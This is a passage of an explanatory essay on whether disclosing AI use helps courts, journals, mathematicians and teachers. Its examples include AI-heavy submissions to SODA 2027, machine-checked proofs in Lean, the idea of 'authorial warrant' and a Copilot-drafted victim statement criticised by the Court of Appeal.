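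As invented cases become rarer, the remaining errors are harder to find. If a brief cites 40 cases, software can confirm in seconds that they all exist, but a person who spends 15 minutes checking whether each one supports the argument needs ten hours. Hicks adds that a case may be real and accurately quoted but no longer good law, which takes another kind of database to discover, and that only a lawyer who knows the client can tell when a brief concedes a point that should have been contested. She cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded such points. A judge can still catch these errors without knowing who wrote the brief, but doing so takes much more work.

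### Why journals find errors less easily

In a lawsuit, opposing lawyers have every reason to look up a doubtful citation. Journals and conferences depend mostly on unpaid reviewers, who gain nothing by finding a fault and often don't read the whole paper. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes this problem at SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had 42 papers to review, and at least 12 were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of the 12 were obviously bad. The others were harder to spot, and one received good scores from experts who read its polished opening pages and did not notice that the later proofs had no substance. SODA guarantees only that reviewers will read the abstract, the references and the first ten pages.

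One group of researchers admitted that they had never read their own paper. They were testing whether a fully AI-written paper could get past human referees, and they planned to use the referees' comments to train their model.

Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences must urgently require detailed disclosure. SODA already had a mandate, but he calls it too vague to be useful. Authors who violated it rarely faced discipline, and few honest authors disclosed enough to help a reviewer. His own essay shows the detail he wants. He names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists its uses, including a search for legal precedents and help with the bibliography. He adds that a human wrote all the text. From this, a sceptical reader would know to check the precedents first.

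His evidence also supports the other side. People who submit a paper they have never read are unlikely to describe their AI use accurately, even on a better form, and a referee would have had to read the empty proofs to expose them. A precise rule would help most after such authors confess, because it would give the committee clear grounds for rejection.

Leung has a stronger argument for research in which AI produced or analysed the data. She wants authors to describe the AI in the Methods section, as they would any other instrument. Suppose researchers sort 2,000 patients' comments into complaints and compliments. The table of results would look the same whether a chatbot or two trained assistants did the sorting, but the likely errors differ. A reviewer who knows about the chatbot can ask how the researchers tested it.

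The commenters on Staiman's article had a similar disagreement. One proposed that authors submit references in a standard format so that a simple program could confirm that each exists. Someone replied that the serious problems are in the data and results, where even good reviewers can't detect some uses of AI, whether the author is manipulating the findings or has made an honest mistake. Another doubted that editors could judge every paper on its merits if submissions rose tenfold, and feared that they would rely on authors' reputations instead, shutting out newcomers.

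### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can use a much stricter check than a referee. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. *Ethical guidelines for AI use in mathematical research*, a preprint by a philosopher of mathematics, describes systems in which a language model proposes proofs and such a program rejects those that fail. Lean would have rejected the empty proofs at SODA, whoever wrote them.

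A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0 unless the author specifies a type of number that can be negative. Lean will therefore accept a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, even though this is false for ordinary subtraction. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, and the reader doesn't need to know who or what wrote either.

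Once someone has done both checks, disclosing AI use adds nothing to confidence that the theorem is true. But Lean also accepts proofs copied from old papers, so someone has to search the literature to find out whether the result is original. Lean also can't determine whose idea the proof was. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, holds that proofs should provide understanding as well as certainty, but an author can submit a formal proof without being able to explain why it works. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their tools, prompts and methods and leaves humans responsible for crediting others properly, according to Leiden University (2026).

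Mathematicians who want to be open about AI may hesitate because a general statement seems to give away credit. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) suggests that authors plainly acknowledge the tool and add a careful sentence about its intellectual contribution only if it made one. Someone who used a chatbot to tidy an introduction would then not seem to be saying that it found the proof.

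### Whether authors can defend their claims

Mirończuk uses the term "authorial warrant" for a contributor's capacity to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of a paper. He argues that a disclosure describes how someone used a model but can't establish that they kept this capacity.

Two authors may both disclose that a model suggested citations but use the suggestions differently. One reads every source and searches elsewhere too, while the other lets the list decide which studies count. Mirończuk calls the first use routine delegation and the second cognitive delegation, because in the second the model's output has shaped the author's judgment. He accepts cognitive delegation if the author evaluates the result suitably, for example by testing code or comparing rival interpretations of the data, even if the author could not have produced the result from scratch.

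One objection is that large research teams already publish papers that no single member could defend in full. In response, Mirončuk would require each person to defend only the claims in their own contribution, including whatever they delegated to AI. He would also have authors declare that they followed sound practices instead of listing their tools, though he concedes that dishonest authors could lie.

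To find out whether authors understand their work, someone has to question them, for example in a thesis defence, a reply to reviewers or a conversation without AI at hand. An examiner can do this whether or not the authors disclosed any AI use. But Mirończuk warns that a single exchange isn't conclusive and that nobody has tested how fair or practical this would be. ICLR, with nearly 20,000 submissions, could hardly interview all its authors.

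### When the process is the point

Some institutions need to know how a person did the work, and even a flawless result can't tell them.

| What the institution wants to know | Can it find out from the finished work? | What an honest disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Are the citations real and accurate? | Yes, by looking them up and reading them | Little |
| Is the proof correct? | Yes, with a proof assistant and a person who reads the theorem | Little |
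| Are the data and analysis sound? | Partly, if it can rerun the analysis | Which steps to examine |
| Whose ideas are these? | No | The author's account of who or what contributed |
| What has the student learned? | No, unless the student worked under supervision | Which parts the student did alone |
| Did a reviewer keep the manuscript confidential? | No | Whether the reviewer gave it to a chatbot |
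| Are these the witness's own words? | No | Who or what wrote them |

In coursework, the essay matters mainly as evidence of learning. Mirończuk cites a randomised study in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower on a test 45 days later than those who had studied by traditional methods. In another experiment, people who used ChatGPT freely did better on a creative task but lost the advantage when they later worked alone. Those who thought of their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop them did best on the later task. Two students could therefore hand in equally good essays and have learned different amounts, partly because of the order in which they worked. A supervised exam or an oral test lets a teacher measure learning without relying on a declaration, but neither suits a term-long project.

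Checking that a review is accurate and fair also can't show whether the reviewer kept the manuscript confidential. *Beyond AI disclosure* (Tursunbayeva and Morgan-Thomas, 2026) so proposes two separate thresholds, one to protect material entrusted to a reviewer or editor and one to keep a human responsible for the reasoning. Courts need the same distinction. A judge can check whether a brief's citations are real without a certificate, but nobody can tell from the brief what its author typed into a chatbot. The promise about confidential information is therefore the hardest of Judge Vaden's requirements to replace by checking the brief.

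The value of testimony depends on its source, even when everything in it is true. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report on a case of grievous bodily harm in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, one that would secure the highest sentence. Such a statement is supposed to give the court a person's own account of the harm. Even if Copilot had invented nothing, the judge would have been reading a chatbot's attempt to secure a longer sentence. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but wrote that "no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement" in that way.
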